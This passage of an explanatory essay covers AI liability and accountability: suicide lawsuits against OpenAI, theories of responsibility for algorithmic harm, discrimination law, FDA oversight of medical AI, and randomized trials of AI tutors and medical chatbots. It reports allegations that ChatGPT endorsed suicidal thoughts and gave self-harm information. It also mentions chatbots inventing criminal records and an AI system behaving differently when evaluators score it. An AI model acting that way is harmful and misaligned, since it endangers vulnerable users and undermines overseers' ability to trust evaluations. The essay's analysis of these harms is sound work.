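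OpenAI responded in November 2025 that Adam's death resulted at least partly from his misuse or unforeseeable use of ChatGPT. Its terms barred people under 18 from using the service without a parent's consent, and barred everyone from using it for self-harm or bypassing its safeguards. The company also said that Adam had thought about suicide before he began using ChatGPT, and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

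The argument from the terms of use is weak under product liability, because a provider can easily foresee that teenagers will use a free chatbot without asking their parents and that some people in despair will confide in it. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or about 1.2 million of some 800 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI's points about causation are stronger, because the Raines have to show that a safer chatbot would probably have made a difference to a boy who was already at risk.

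The terms matter even less when the person who dies never used the product. In another case, a man killed his mother and then himself, and the plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT played a role. The mother had not agreed to any terms, just as the couple beside the Tahoe had not read Tesla's manual. In April 2026, a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause the suit in favour of related state court cases, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

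At the end of January 2026, a San Francisco judge coordinated *Raine* with other California cases against OpenAI. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counts 13 cases in the group, while National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) counts 12. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave people information about how to harm themselves. Coordination lets one judge manage the evidence and legal questions the cases share, but does not decide whether ChatGPT is defective. In October 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents some of the families, announced three more suits against OpenAI, including one over the death of a 15-year-old.

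### Whether everything is foreseeable

Providers can object that foreseeability sets no real limit on liability for a tool that can do almost anything. A saw maker can list the ways people hurt themselves with saws, but a chatbot maker can foresee that someone will use its product to plan a murder, decide to stop taking a medicine or write a ransom note. If each of these counts as foreseeable, the company is liable for nearly all harm from foolish or malicious use.

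Foreseeable misuse does not create liability by itself. Kitchen knife makers know that some people will stab others, but they aren't liable for stabbings because no design would prevent them and still cut meat. A plaintiff using the risk-utility test has to identify a precaution that would have cost less than the harm it would have prevented.

Suppose a provider could add a check that interrupts conversations about self-harm and offers help. It would cost $4 million a year to run, and would also interrupt a million harmless conversations a year, at a cost to users of $1 per conversation. If the check prevents one death every two years, and the law values a death at $12 million, it avoids $6 million of harm a year for $5 million, so leaving it out is unreasonable. Refusing to discuss feelings at all might prevent another death every two years, but it would probably cost lonely or grieving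 users far more than the additional $6 million of harm it avoids each year, so the provider need not do it.

Providers also know more about misuse than the objection suggests. Millions of people ask chatbots about the same few subjects, and the most dangerous of these are well known, even if the possible uses may be unlimited. A provider that hosts its model can also learn about particular users. In April 2026, a woman told a California court that her ex-boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan threats and violence against her. The judge ordered OpenAI to keep his account locked (Bloomberg Government, *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*). OpenAI said it had suspended the account as soon as it heard about him. After such a warning, further misuse by that person is plainly foreseeable.

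The objection has more force when nobody gave a warning. A woman has sued OpenAI in Florida, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman in the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. The company replied that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Whether the shooting was foreseeable depends on how one describes it. OpenAI could foresee that some user would plan an attack, but perhaps not that this user would. Courts have no formula for choosing between these descriptions, and people judging in hindsight tend to favour the broader one.

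Lawmakers can reduce this uncertainty by naming the outcomes that providers must prevent, as the EU did for intimate images. Requiring an outcome to be reproducible also helps, because regulators can then test for it before anyone gets hurt. This works for a few serious harms that people can describe in advance, but it would have helped the woman with epilepsy only if someone had listed medication schedules.

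Courts can also choose a liability test with general-purpose tools in mind. Ordinary users have fairly clear expectations of a ladder, but they disagree about what a chatbot should do when a sixteen-year-old asks it to keep a secret. A jury that considers only users' expectations may also overlook the people the proposed safeguard would hurt, since none of them is in court. The risk-utility test requires the jury to consider the harm to those people, so it suits chatbots better, even though it makes plaintiffs' cases more expensive to prove.

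## Who is accountable for harm that nobody intended

A court can order a company to pay for an injury without deciding that anyone behaved badly. The money helps the injured person, but paying it doesn't establish what went wrong or who will stop it from happening again. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Moss and colleagues, 2022) therefore distinguishes liability, which means compensating victims, from accountability, which means stepping forward to answer for what happened.

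When someone does harm on purpose, it is usually clear who is accountable. Unintended harm from software often results from many small decisions that seemed reasonable to the people who made them, and each of them can blame somebody else.

### Nissenbaum's four barriers

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described this problem in her 1996 article "Accountability in a Computerized Society". She started from Joel Feinberg's account of blame, in which a person is to blame for a harm if they caused it and their action was faulty. She identified four barriers to finding such a person or making them answer for it. In the 2022 paper, she and three colleagues applied the same barriers to machine learning.

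The problem of "many hands" is that when many people contribute to a system, it is hard to tell who caused a harm. One of Nissenbaum's examples was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave massive overdoses to six patients between 1985 and 1987. The software had errors, the manufacturer had removed hardware locks that protected patients on earlier models, and operators had grown used to cryptic error messages. Machine learning involves even more people. One team chooses the data, another trains the model, and another company may adapt it for a use neither team considered. Cooper and colleagues think the original developers may share the blame for a bad use of the model if they did not say clearly what it was suitable for. They also think tracing such harms is a technical challenge that people can solve.

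Calling errors "bugs" hides whether anyone was at fault. Programmers have long described errors as an unavoidable part of writing software, and machine learning makes this excuse more believable because a statistical model is bound to be wrong sometimes. Cooper and colleagues imagine a skin cancer detector that is 94% accurate in testing. If it is equally accurate on 10,000 patients, it will misdiagnose about 600 of them, and its developers can say they expected those errors. If it does much worse, they can call the drop in accuracy a bug. Either way, nobody is held accountable for the misdiagnoses. But somebody decided that 94% was good enough, and that person can explain why.

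Which errors count as unavoidable also changes. Once a tool can catch a certain kind of error, a programmer who doesn't use it is careless.

The third barrier is "the computer as scapegoat". Nissenbaum compared blaming a computer to blaming the bullet in a shooting. The bullet is part of what causes the death, but it has no intentions. People can also blame mathematics. When journalists reported racial bias in a tool that courts used to predict reoffending, its maker, Northpointe, replied that different mathematical definitions of fairness are incompatible. These definitions often are incompatible, but people still chose which one to use.

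The last barrier is "ownership without liability", in which software companies claim strong property rights in their programs while disclaiming responsibility for them in the terms of use. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* adds that companies now cite trade secrets when they refuse independent audits, so ownership can also hide evidence of fault. A company may also blame its customers for misusing a product whose instructions were unclear or misleading. The paper calls this the "human user as scapegoat" and gives Tesla's Autopilot as an example. Three years later, a Florida jury divided the blame between Tesla and a driver.

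These barriers can weaken. Cooper and colleagues point out that many computer scientists came to expect developers to look for algorithmic discrimination and correct it, when they could have dismissed it as a bug or a fact about statistics. The paper also recommends audits at each stage of development, which would show where a fault entered, and permanent institutions with the power to demand explanations. It draws on the political scientist Mark Bovens, who defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a "forum", such as a regulator or a court, that can question the actor and may impose penalties. On this view, a company that publishes an apology has not been accountable unless someone could have required it to explain further.

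### The responsibility gap

Nissenbaum assumed that someone is usually to blame and that the difficulty is in finding them. In a 2004 article, "The responsibility gap", the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that with some machines there may be nobody to find:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can know enough about its behaviour and have enough control over it.
2. When a machine goes on learning in use, neither its manufacturer nor its operator can fully predict or control what it will do.
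3. Therefore, nobody is responsible for some of what such machines do.

Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot fill.

The first premise is too strong if it requires people to foresee the particular event. A dog's owner can foresee that an untrained dog might bite someone in a playground without knowing when it will happen. If the owner lets it loose there, they are to blame for the bite. Likewise, a company that releases a system it knows to be unpredictable has made a choice about risk that people can assess. The computer ethicist Deborah Johnson argued in 2015 that whether a responsibility gap appears depends on the practices people adopt for assigning responsibility, not on the technology alone.

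The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci (2021) divide the responsibility gap into four. People may be unable to find anyone to blame, to get an explanation from those involved, to hold public officials to account, or to get designers and users to take responsibility for preventing harm. The distinction is useful because the gaps can occur separately. If a company tested a system thoroughly and it then failed in a way nobody could have anticipated, blaming anyone would be unfair, but the company can still explain what happened and fix the system.

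Some responsibility gaps may be welcome. John Danaher (2022) argues that when every option is terrible, such as deciding which patient gets the last ventilator, delegating the choice to a machine could spare a person from blame. That might comfort the doctor, but the hospital would still owe the families an explanation of the machine's decision.

### Blame on the nearest operator

People often blame somebody for unintended harm, but it may be the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) called this the "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a highly automated system, the human operator may absorb the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

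One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, but a light on the control panel showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators misjudged the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. Another case is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot had disconnected, so the pilots had to fly by hand at high altitude with confusing information. One of them kept raising the nose until the aircraft stalled. The operators and pilots made mistakes, but Elish argues that accounts centred on human error leave out how automation had shaped what they knew and how much practice they had.

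A few well-documented accidents show why having a human check a machine may move the blame without preventing the harm, though they can't show how often this happens. Suppose an AI tool makes a serious error in one of every 200 patient summaries, and a doctor has to approve 100 summaries a day. The doctor will see an error about once every two days. If the doctor catches 80% of them, one dangerous summary will get through about every ten working days with the doctor's signature on it. An investigator who sees only that summary may conclude that the doctor was careless, but the hospital decided how many summaries the doctor had to check.

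### Risky agents without intentions

Many legal rules depend on what somebody intended or knew. An AI system has no intentions in the ordinary sense, so a company might escape such rules by using software for work that an employee used to do. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin of Yale Law School address this problem in "The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions" (2024).

Ayres and Balkin compare AI programs to legal agents because the programs act on behalf of the people who design, deploy and use them. Unlike human agents, however, the programs lack intentions. The law already has ways to deal with people whose intentions are unknown or irrelevant. It can presume that they intended the foreseeable consequences of their actions, require them to take reasonable care, or hold them strictly liable. Ayres and Balkin would apply these objective standards to AI and place the duties on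 the people and companies behind it. They argue that replacing a human agent with a program should not reduce anyone's duty of care.

Ayres and Balkin use defamation as an example. American law protects speakers from some defamation claims unless they knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. A chatbot that invents a criminal record for a real person has no guilty state of mind for a court to find. Under an objective standard, the court would consider whether the chatbot's designers had taken reasonable steps to make such inventions less likely. For copyright, Ayres and Balkin similarly suggest tying a company's legal protection to the precautions it takes against infringing outputs.

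An objective standard removes the excuse that nobody had a guilty mind. It doesn't settle how much care is reasonable for a new technology, or how to divide responsibility when a provider, a hospital and a doctor all fell short. It is also a poor guide to how much punishment someone deserves, because a well-meaning designer and a malicious one can breach it in the same way.

Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, start from the same worry but measure the system instead. They are concerned about AI agents that carry out long plans, because harm may come from a chain of actions that no person specified or anticipated. Their Functional Intentionality Test would score how far a system behaves as if it had intentions. Evaluators would give it 0 to 4 points for each of five features:

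- purpose (*P*), or keeping to a stable objective;
- foresight (*F*), or anticipating later consequences;
- volition (*V*), or starting actions that nobody asked for;
- temporal commitment (*T*), or persisting over time and through interruptions;
- coherence (*C*), or choosing steps that fit together and serve the goal.

The score is the average:

FIT = (*P* + *F* + *V* + *T* + *C*) / 5

A system that scores below 1 is at level 0, and one that scores 3.6 or more is at level 4, the highest. Chiappetta and Mahari estimate that a tool which drafts and revises contracts with little supervision would score about 3.0, the bottom of level 3. They would then limit the changes the tool could make alone and require a lawyer to approve important clauses. Liability would stay with people, and the test is not meant to show that a system is conscious or can bear blame.

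A test like this could help a company decide how closely to supervise an agent, but the average score can mislead. Suppose the contract tool scores 3 on every feature, and its developers then make it plan less far ahead, so its foresight score drops to 0. Its overall score falls to 2.4, which is level 2, even though it now inserts clauses without anticipating what they could cost the client. Chiappetta and Mahari recommend looking at the separate scores and restricting independent action when foresight is poor, which is better than relying on the level.

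The test also can't show whether a system is harmful or whether anyone was careless. The hospital algorithm only calculated a number for each patient, so it would presumably score near the bottom, yet it affected far more people than most contract tools will. Nobody has validated the proposed test, and its thresholds are provisional. Chiappetta and Mahari also acknowledge that a system might behave differently when evaluators are scoring it. Ayres and Balkin's approach is more useful for deciding who must answer after an accident, because it examines what people did.

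### Effect and intent in discrimination law

American courts have spent more than fifty years deciding when causing harm is enough to break the law and when someone must also have intended it. Their answers have varied from law to law.

In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), Black workers challenged the hiring rules at a power station in North Carolina. The company had openly kept Black employees in its lowest-paid department. On the day in 1965 when the Civil Rights Act's ban on employment discrimination took effect, it began requiring new employees to pass two aptitude tests to work in any other department. It also required a high school diploma for the better jobs. In the 1960 census, 34% of White men in the state had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. White employees hired before the diploma rule did the same jobs well without diplomas.

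The Supreme Court ruled against the company because its requirement shut out Black workers and had no proven connection to the job. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, and the company paid most of the cost of high school courses for its workers. The Court held that good intentions did not excuse the requirement, because Congress had directed the Act at "the consequences of employment practices, not simply the motivation".

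Five years later, in *Washington v. Davis*, the Court considered a written test for police recruits in Washington, D.C., which Black applicants failed about four times as often as White applicants. The claim against the test relied on the Constitution, and the Court held that a racially unequal effect does not violate the guarantee of equal protection unless there is a discriminatory purpose, though the effect can be evidence of one. The justices worried that judging laws by their effects alone would threaten many taxes, welfare rules and licensing laws that burden poorer people more.

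In a 1979 case about job preferences for veterans, most of whom were men, the Supreme Court said that discriminatory purpose means acting "because of" a harmful effect, not merely "in spite of" it. The doctrine of double effect draws a similar distinction between intending harm and foreseeing it. A government agency that knowingly keeps a biased algorithm because it is cheap may therefore comply with the Constitution, while an employer that does the same may break employment law.

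Congress wrote the *Griggs* approach into the Civil Rights Act in 1991. A disparate impact case has three steps:

1. The worker shows that a particular practice disadvantages a protected group.
2. The employer has to show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that an alternative would serve the employer's needs with less discriminatory effect and that the employer refuses to adopt it.

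Suppose an employer's screening software advances 300 of 600 White applicants and 60 of 200 Black applicants. The rates are 50% and 30%, so Black applicants advance at 60% of the White rate. That is below the 80% threshold that federal agencies adopted as a rule of thumb in 1978, though a court would also consider statistical significance. The employer might then show that the software's scores predict good work. But if the scores would predict good work just as well without counting gaps in employment, and ignoring those gaps would close most of the difference in rates, an employer who refused to make that change would lose.

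Under the Civil Rights Act of 1991, workers can get punitive damages only for intentional discrimination. For disparate impact, courts can order back pay and changes to the practice, so an employer may have to correct an unfair effect even if nobody concludes that it meant to discriminate.

Critics of the effects standard argue that it pushes employers to hire and promote by race to balance their numbers. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court considered New Haven's decision to discard the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because too few Black candidates had done well. The Court ruled that this was intentional discrimination, because the city lacked strong evidence that using the results would have made it liable under the effects standard. The criticism has some force when an employer looks only at the first step. The second and third steps protect practices that employers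 need and give them a reason to look for less harmful ones.

*Mobley v. Workday* concerns whether a provider of hiring software can be responsible for discrimination along with the employers who use it. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and got none. One rejection allegedly arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied. Workday argued that its customers make the hiring decisions. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination but let his disparate impact claims proceed. She held that Workday could be the employers' agent if, as Mobley alleged, its software helped screen applicants rather than just applying criteria the employers had set.

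In May 2025, she allowed the age discrimination claim to proceed as a collective action, which other applicants over 40 could join. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates. But the agency theory makes sense for this kind of harm, because each employer sees only its own applicants, while Workday could compare results across many employers.

The federal government has turned against the effects standard. In April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to stop prioritising disparate impact enforcement, arguing that the standard forces employers to consider race and undermines merit. That September, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which investigates workplace complaints, told its staff to close pending charges based only on disparate impact. In December 2025, the Justice Department repealed its disparate impact regulations for organisations that receive federal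 money.

An executive order can't repeal a statute, so workers can still sue employers under the 1991 law, though they must collect evidence without the commission's help. Some states have instead added protections. An Illinois law that took effect in January 2026 bars employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating against workers, whatever the employers intended. Patients have less recourse than workers because, since a 2001 Supreme Court decision, private individuals have been unable to sue under the kind of regulation that the Justice Department repealed, so only the government could enforce it.

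### Developers or doctors

In October 2026, makers and users of medical AI disagreed in comments on the FDA's discussion paper about who should be accountable for the technology. Vaidya reported that groups representing hospitals and doctors wanted the makers to be responsible.

Hospitals and medical groups had made similar arguments before. In comments to the FDA, they agreed that someone should monitor AI devices after sale but said that this was the manufacturers' job, according to Healthcare Dive. The American Hospital Association's *AHA Letter to FDA on AI enabled Medical Devices* (2025), on behalf of nearly 5,000 hospitals and other organisations, asked for evaluation standards that vendors and developers would have to meet after a device is in use. The American Medical Association wants the law to limit doctors' liability for AI errors, and says that worries about liability make doctors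 hesitate to use AI.

One good reason for their position is that a doctor usually can't inspect a model's training data or test it on thousands of cases. Many practices also have nobody to do this work. Healthcare Innovation's *What Clinical Groups Told HHS They Need to Accelerate AI Adoption* reports a January 2026 poll of 328 medical group leaders in which 56% had no formal AI policy or governance structure, 22% were developing one, and 20% had one in place. If every clinic had to evaluate every tool, the work would be very expensive and many clinics would do it badly.

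The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) argues that the FDA should consider what happens between a device's output and the patient's treatment, including whether a human reviews the output and how qualified that person is. It does not ask the FDA to put all the responsibility on doctors. The Chamber also wants companies to show that a device performs specific tasks safely under its intended conditions, rather than that it is generally competent. Other industry groups have resisted new duties. RAPS reported that after a 2024 advisory meeting, AdvaMed, which represents device makers, said the FDA's existing powers were enough for generative AI, while the American College of Radiology wanted the agency to update its pathways.

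The FDA can reasonably count a doctor's review as a safeguard, because an error that the doctor catches doesn't hurt anyone. But the review could lower a device's risk rating even when the doctor has too little time or information to catch errors. The company would then have less to prove, and the doctor would become a "moral crumple zone", blamed for errors they had little chance of catching. To avoid this, the FDA could count a reviewer as a safeguard only when the company has shown that reviewers catch the errors in realistic conditions.

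The hospitals' argument also has a limit, because makers can't test everything. Keith Dreyer, the chief data science officer at Mass General Brigham, told MedTech Dive that his organisation has 2,000 scanners and "none of them are the same". A company can't realistically make one device work on all of them, he said, so someone has to validate it. Only the hospital has those scanners and knows how its staff use the results.

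The federal health department's rule against discrimination required physicians to make "reasonable efforts" to identify and reduce discriminatory harm from algorithms. The American Medical Association had opposed that part of the proposal. The duty seems fair if "reasonable" depends on what a physician can find out. A large hospital can compare results across groups of patients, but a doctor working alone could do little more than read what the maker discloses and report suspicious results.

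### Control over effects

Both sides in this dispute rely on the idea that responsibility should follow control over effects. Someone controls an effect, in the relevant sense, if they could have changed it at a reasonable cost and knew, or could have found out, that they needed to. This principle gives clear answers in many ordinary cases:

| What went wrong | Who had the most control |
|---|---|
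| The tool gives the wrong dose of a common drug in every hospital | The provider, which could have tested it once for everyone |
| An update makes the tool less accurate | The provider, which chose when to release it |
| The tool fails on a type of scanner the provider said it had not tested | The hospital, which chose to use it there |
| Doctors have 20 seconds to check each result | The hospital, which set the workload |
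| A doctor sees a clear warning and ignores it | The doctor |

The principle also explains why the moral crumple zone is unfair. The operator is the last person who could have stopped the accident, but perhaps only in theory.

Control doesn't divide neatly into shares, though. If a provider hides a fault and a hospital ignores complaints about it, either could have prevented the harm, and neither is less to blame because of the other. Blame therefore doesn't have to add up to 100%, although a court still has to divide the damages so that the patient isn't paid twice.

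The principle also has to cover the decision to give up control, as when a company publishes a model for anyone to download. Otherwise, the company could escape responsibility by releasing the model in the way that makes later harm hardest to stop. The decision should be judged by what the company could have foreseen at the time. The same applies to a clinic that buys a tool it can't check. The clinic can't be blamed for a hidden defect in the tool's model, but it did control whether to use the tool on patients.

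Compensation may reasonably follow a different rule, since an injured patient needs money even if nobody could have prevented the injury. Cooper and colleagues support strict liability for harms that many people contributed to, so that victims do not have to bear the losses from bad luck. They would place liability on whoever is best able to prevent the harm, which would also give that party a strong reason to be careful.

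The FDA can settle only part of the dispute between developers and doctors. It regulates devices and their makers, but malpractice claims against doctors mostly depend on state law, so the FDA can't give doctors the liability protection they want. It could, however, require companies to disclose which scanners, patients and tasks they have tested. Hospitals would then know what they still had to check, and would have a much weaker excuse for not checking it.

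## Testing AI systems with the people who use them

To show that a doctor's review makes an AI tool safer, a company has to observe doctors reviewing the tool's output, not just test the software. But Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023) collected the safety evaluations they knew of for *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* and found few that involved users or looked at wider effects.

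The researchers, who worked at Google DeepMind, distinguish three levels at which an evaluation can look. They illustrate them with misinformation:

- Capability is what a system can produce. Testers might count how many of a chatbot's answers are false.
- Human interaction is what happens to people who use the system or see its output. An experiment might measure whether they believe the false answers.
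- Systemic impact is the effect on society, the economy or the environment. Researchers might study whether people's trust in the news declines.

Capability tests are usually the cheapest evaluations, and a provider can run them before release. Weidinger and colleagues call them critical but insufficient, because whether a false answer misleads anyone depends on who is asking and how the app presents the answer. Experiments with users can measure some of these effects, though they can miss effects that are tiny for each person but large across a population.

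The higher levels don't replace the lower ones. If people make bad decisions with a chatbot, researchers still have to test the chatbot alone to learn whether its knowledge was the problem.

### What counts as an effect

For a group of people, the average effect of having access to a system is:

effect = average outcome with access − average outcome without access

Nobody can make the same decision both with and without a chatbot, so researchers have to compare different people. Comparing people who chose to use the system with people who didn't can be misleading. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes Goblins, a maths website with an AI tutor that reached 6,000 middle school students in Deer Valley, Arizona. Students who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 standard deviations higher on a year-end test than similar students who used it less or not at all.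 A gain of that size would move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. But the regular users may have been more motivated, and might have done as well without the tutor.

The gap between users and non-users has two parts:

observed gap = effect on the users + gap that would have existed anyway

Random assignment removes, on average, the differences that already existed between students who get access and those who don't. If a coin toss decides who gets access, motivated students are equally likely to land in either group, and so are students who differ in ways nobody thought to measure. Chance can still leave the groups uneven, especially if they are small, so researchers report a confidence interval, which is roughly the range of effects that fits the data.

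They also normally count everyone they offered access to, including people who never used the tool. Dropping the non-users would bring back the problem of motivation. Counting them also fits the aim of judging deployed effects, because even a tool that works well does no good if nobody uses it.

### From a right answer to a right decision

Suppose a chatbot advises people on whether they need urgent care. It is right 95% of the time when it has all the relevant facts, but only 20% of the time when it doesn't. Half of its users give it the facts. In both halves, 60% of users follow its advice and the rest decide for themselves, which people get right 40% of the time. Of 1,000 users, these would decide correctly:

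| Users | Right after following the advice | Right after ignoring it |
|---|---|---|
| 500 who give all the facts | 285 of 300 | 80 of 200 |
| 500 who leave something out | 60 of 300 | 80 of 200 |

That makes 505 correct decisions, compared with 400 if the chatbot did not exist. The effect is 10.5 percentage points, although someone who compared the chatbot's 95% with people's 40% would have expected 55 points.

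The general formula is:

effect = *c* × (*f* × *a* + (1 − *f*) × *b* − *p*)

Here *c* is the share of users who follow the advice, and *f* is the share who give the chatbot all the facts. The chatbot's accuracy is *a* with the facts and *b* without them, and *p* is people's accuracy on their own. Raising the chatbot's accuracy with the facts from 95% to 100% would add only 1.5 points to the effect. Getting 80% of users to supply the facts, perhaps by having the chatbot ask better questions, would add 13.5 points. If only a quarter of users supplied them, the original chatbot would make people slightly less accurate than they are on their own.

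Bean, Payne and colleagues measured losses of this kind in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2025). They randomly assigned 1,298 adults in the UK to use either one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly an internet search or their own knowledge. Participants read invented cases, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. They chose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered. Three doctors had agreed on the right action for each case, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

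When the researchers gave the models the full cases, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right action less than 44.2% of the time. They chose the right action about as often as the control group, but the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

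Each model mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, partly because users had left out symptoms. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely and found that 16 began with incomplete information, though in seven of those the user mentioned more symptoms later. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which about a third were right. Users' final lists were only slightly more accurate. In one extreme case, two people described symptoms of the same kind of bleeding around the brain in very similar messages, but one got advice to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

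A benchmark (a standard set of test questions) would not have revealed this. The researchers tested the models on exam questions about the same conditions, and in several cases a model scored above 80% while the people using it scored below 20%. They also had a language model play the patient. These simulated patients did better than real people, and their scores poorly predicted which cases real people would get wrong.

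In their study of disclaimers, Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues found that most of the chatbot answers they scored included advice to see a doctor about symptoms. Giving that advice is a capability, but its effect on patients depends on whether they act on it. Bean and colleagues found no significant evidence that people who used a chatbot judged their cases to be more urgent, and all the groups tended to underestimate urgency.

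The participants weren't ill and earned £2.25 each, so they had less reason to be careful than a frightened patient would. The models also date from 2024, and newer ones may well generate better questions, which could help a lot. More medical knowledge would probably help less, since the older models already identified nearly all the conditions when given the full case.

### Three trials of AI tutors

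Education researchers have run some of the largest trials of AI with ordinary users. Three that appeared in 2026 reached different results, and they are interesting largely for how students used the AI tutors.

Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports the most encouraging trial, which involved 1,763 students in 48 maths classrooms in Sierra Leone. Within each school and grade, the researchers randomly chose half the classrooms to use the Gemini chatbot's Guided Learning feature in two of their four weekly maths lessons for eight weeks. Teachers set the learning goals and wrote starting questions, students worked in pairs on a shared device, and the class then discussed what it had learned.

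Maths scores rose by 0.258 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to the 60th. The confidence interval was wide, from 0.027 to 0.488. Google was testing its own product, but an outside firm wrote the tests and scored them without knowing which students had used Gemini.

The average also doesn't show that students who started with stronger maths skills gained more, by 0.195 for each standard deviation of starting skill. If an average student gained 0.258, a student who started one standard deviation below average gained only about 0.06. The company says it wants to fix this difference.

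*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) studied 18 middle schools in Tennessee over two years. Students in the programme practised maths on the Khan Academy website during existing remedial sessions. The site included an AI tutor, Khanmigo, set up to coach them without giving answers. Assignment to the programme raised maths scores by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, about the same as the paper reports for Khan Academy without AI. One likely reason is that students seldom used the tutor. Chalkbeat reported that they largely ignored it, asked it off-topic questions or tried to get it to reveal the answers.

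Khan, who founded Khan Academy but had no part in the trial, emphasises a different estimate in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, which is 0.14 for a full year of active participation. Both figures are useful, but the lower one is better for a district that wants to know what will happen if it buys the programme, because the district's results will include all of its students, not only the active ones.

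The third trial found harm. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues randomly assigned instructors at the University of Maryland to add a GPT-4o study assistant to their courses in autumn 2025. Among sections of the same course, access lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations and participation in online activities, such as discussions and quizzes, by 0.90 standard deviations. The estimated drop in grades was more than twice as large for students who were the first in their families to attend college.

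| | Sierra Leone | Tennessee | Maryland |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the researchers assigned at random | 48 classrooms | Grades within 18 schools | 30 instructors |
| Use of the tutor | 69% of students reached 12 hours | Mostly brief | About 15% of students ever used it |
| Average effect, in standard deviations | +0.258 on a maths test | +0.06 to +0.08 on maths tests | −0.37 in final grades |

The Maryland result is hard to explain. In *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, Bartanen (2026) points out that a tool used so little should have had almost no effect on the average student. If the whole loss had come from the 15% who used the assistant, each of them would have had to lose about 2.5 standard deviations (0.37 ÷ 0.15), enough to turn a middling student into one of the worst in the class. The official assistant may have encouraged students to use other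 chatbots or changed how instructors taught. The result could also be due to chance, because there were only 30 instructors and some grade more strictly than others. Across all courses, the estimated loss was 0.29 and was not statistically significant.

The trial is therefore weak evidence that talking to the assistant makes students learn less, but much better evidence of what happens when a university adds one to its courses and leaves the rest to instructors. Few students opened it, and only two instructors ended the term with it set to guide students towards an answer. The university had sensibly asked for the study before offering the assistant to all 40,000 students.

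A benchmark of teaching skill might have compared the tutors' explanations, but it could not have predicted that 69% of students in one trial would use their tutor for at least 12 hours while 85% in another would never open theirs. Teachers in Sierra Leone built the tutor into their lessons, which probably helps explain the difference. But the trials also differed in the students' ages, the AI models and the lessons the tutors replaced, so they can't establish the cause. Google also didn't test the same lesson plan without Gemini, so some of the gain may have come from the pair work and discussion.

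More use doesn't guarantee more learning. In *Access is Not Enough*, human helpers raised young students' engagement with an AI reading tutor by 71% to 80%, but total use stayed low and reading did not improve.

Researchers also have to choose an outcome that reflects learning, since homework scores alone can make an AI helper look successful. *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) describes a course on mathematical proofs in which 75 students got an AI helper earlier than 78 others. While only the first group had access, its homework scores were 2.56 points higher after adjustment for earlier homework. On the midterm exam, which everyone took without AI, the first group scored an estimated 2.47 points lower after adjustment, though the uncertainty interval included zero.

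### Novices in a biology laboratory

Some AI models outperform experts on biology benchmarks, so governments and AI companies worry that the models could help untrained people make dangerous viruses. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how much such models help novices do laboratory work.

The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use leading AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models' safety classifiers, which normally block dangerous requests, were off. Over eight weeks, participants worked without guidance on tasks based on steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence.

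Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. The researchers had planned for success rates of 40.4% and 18.8%. With nine successes in total, they could detect only a very large effect, so the models may still have made a difference. The confidence interval ran from a 76% reduction in the success rate to more than a doubling.

Other measures suggested a modest benefit. The AI group did better at growing cells (68.8% succeeded, against 55.3%), though this difference could have been chance. It also did better at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Combining the evidence from all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They had not planned this analysis in advance, so it deserves less weight than the main comparison.

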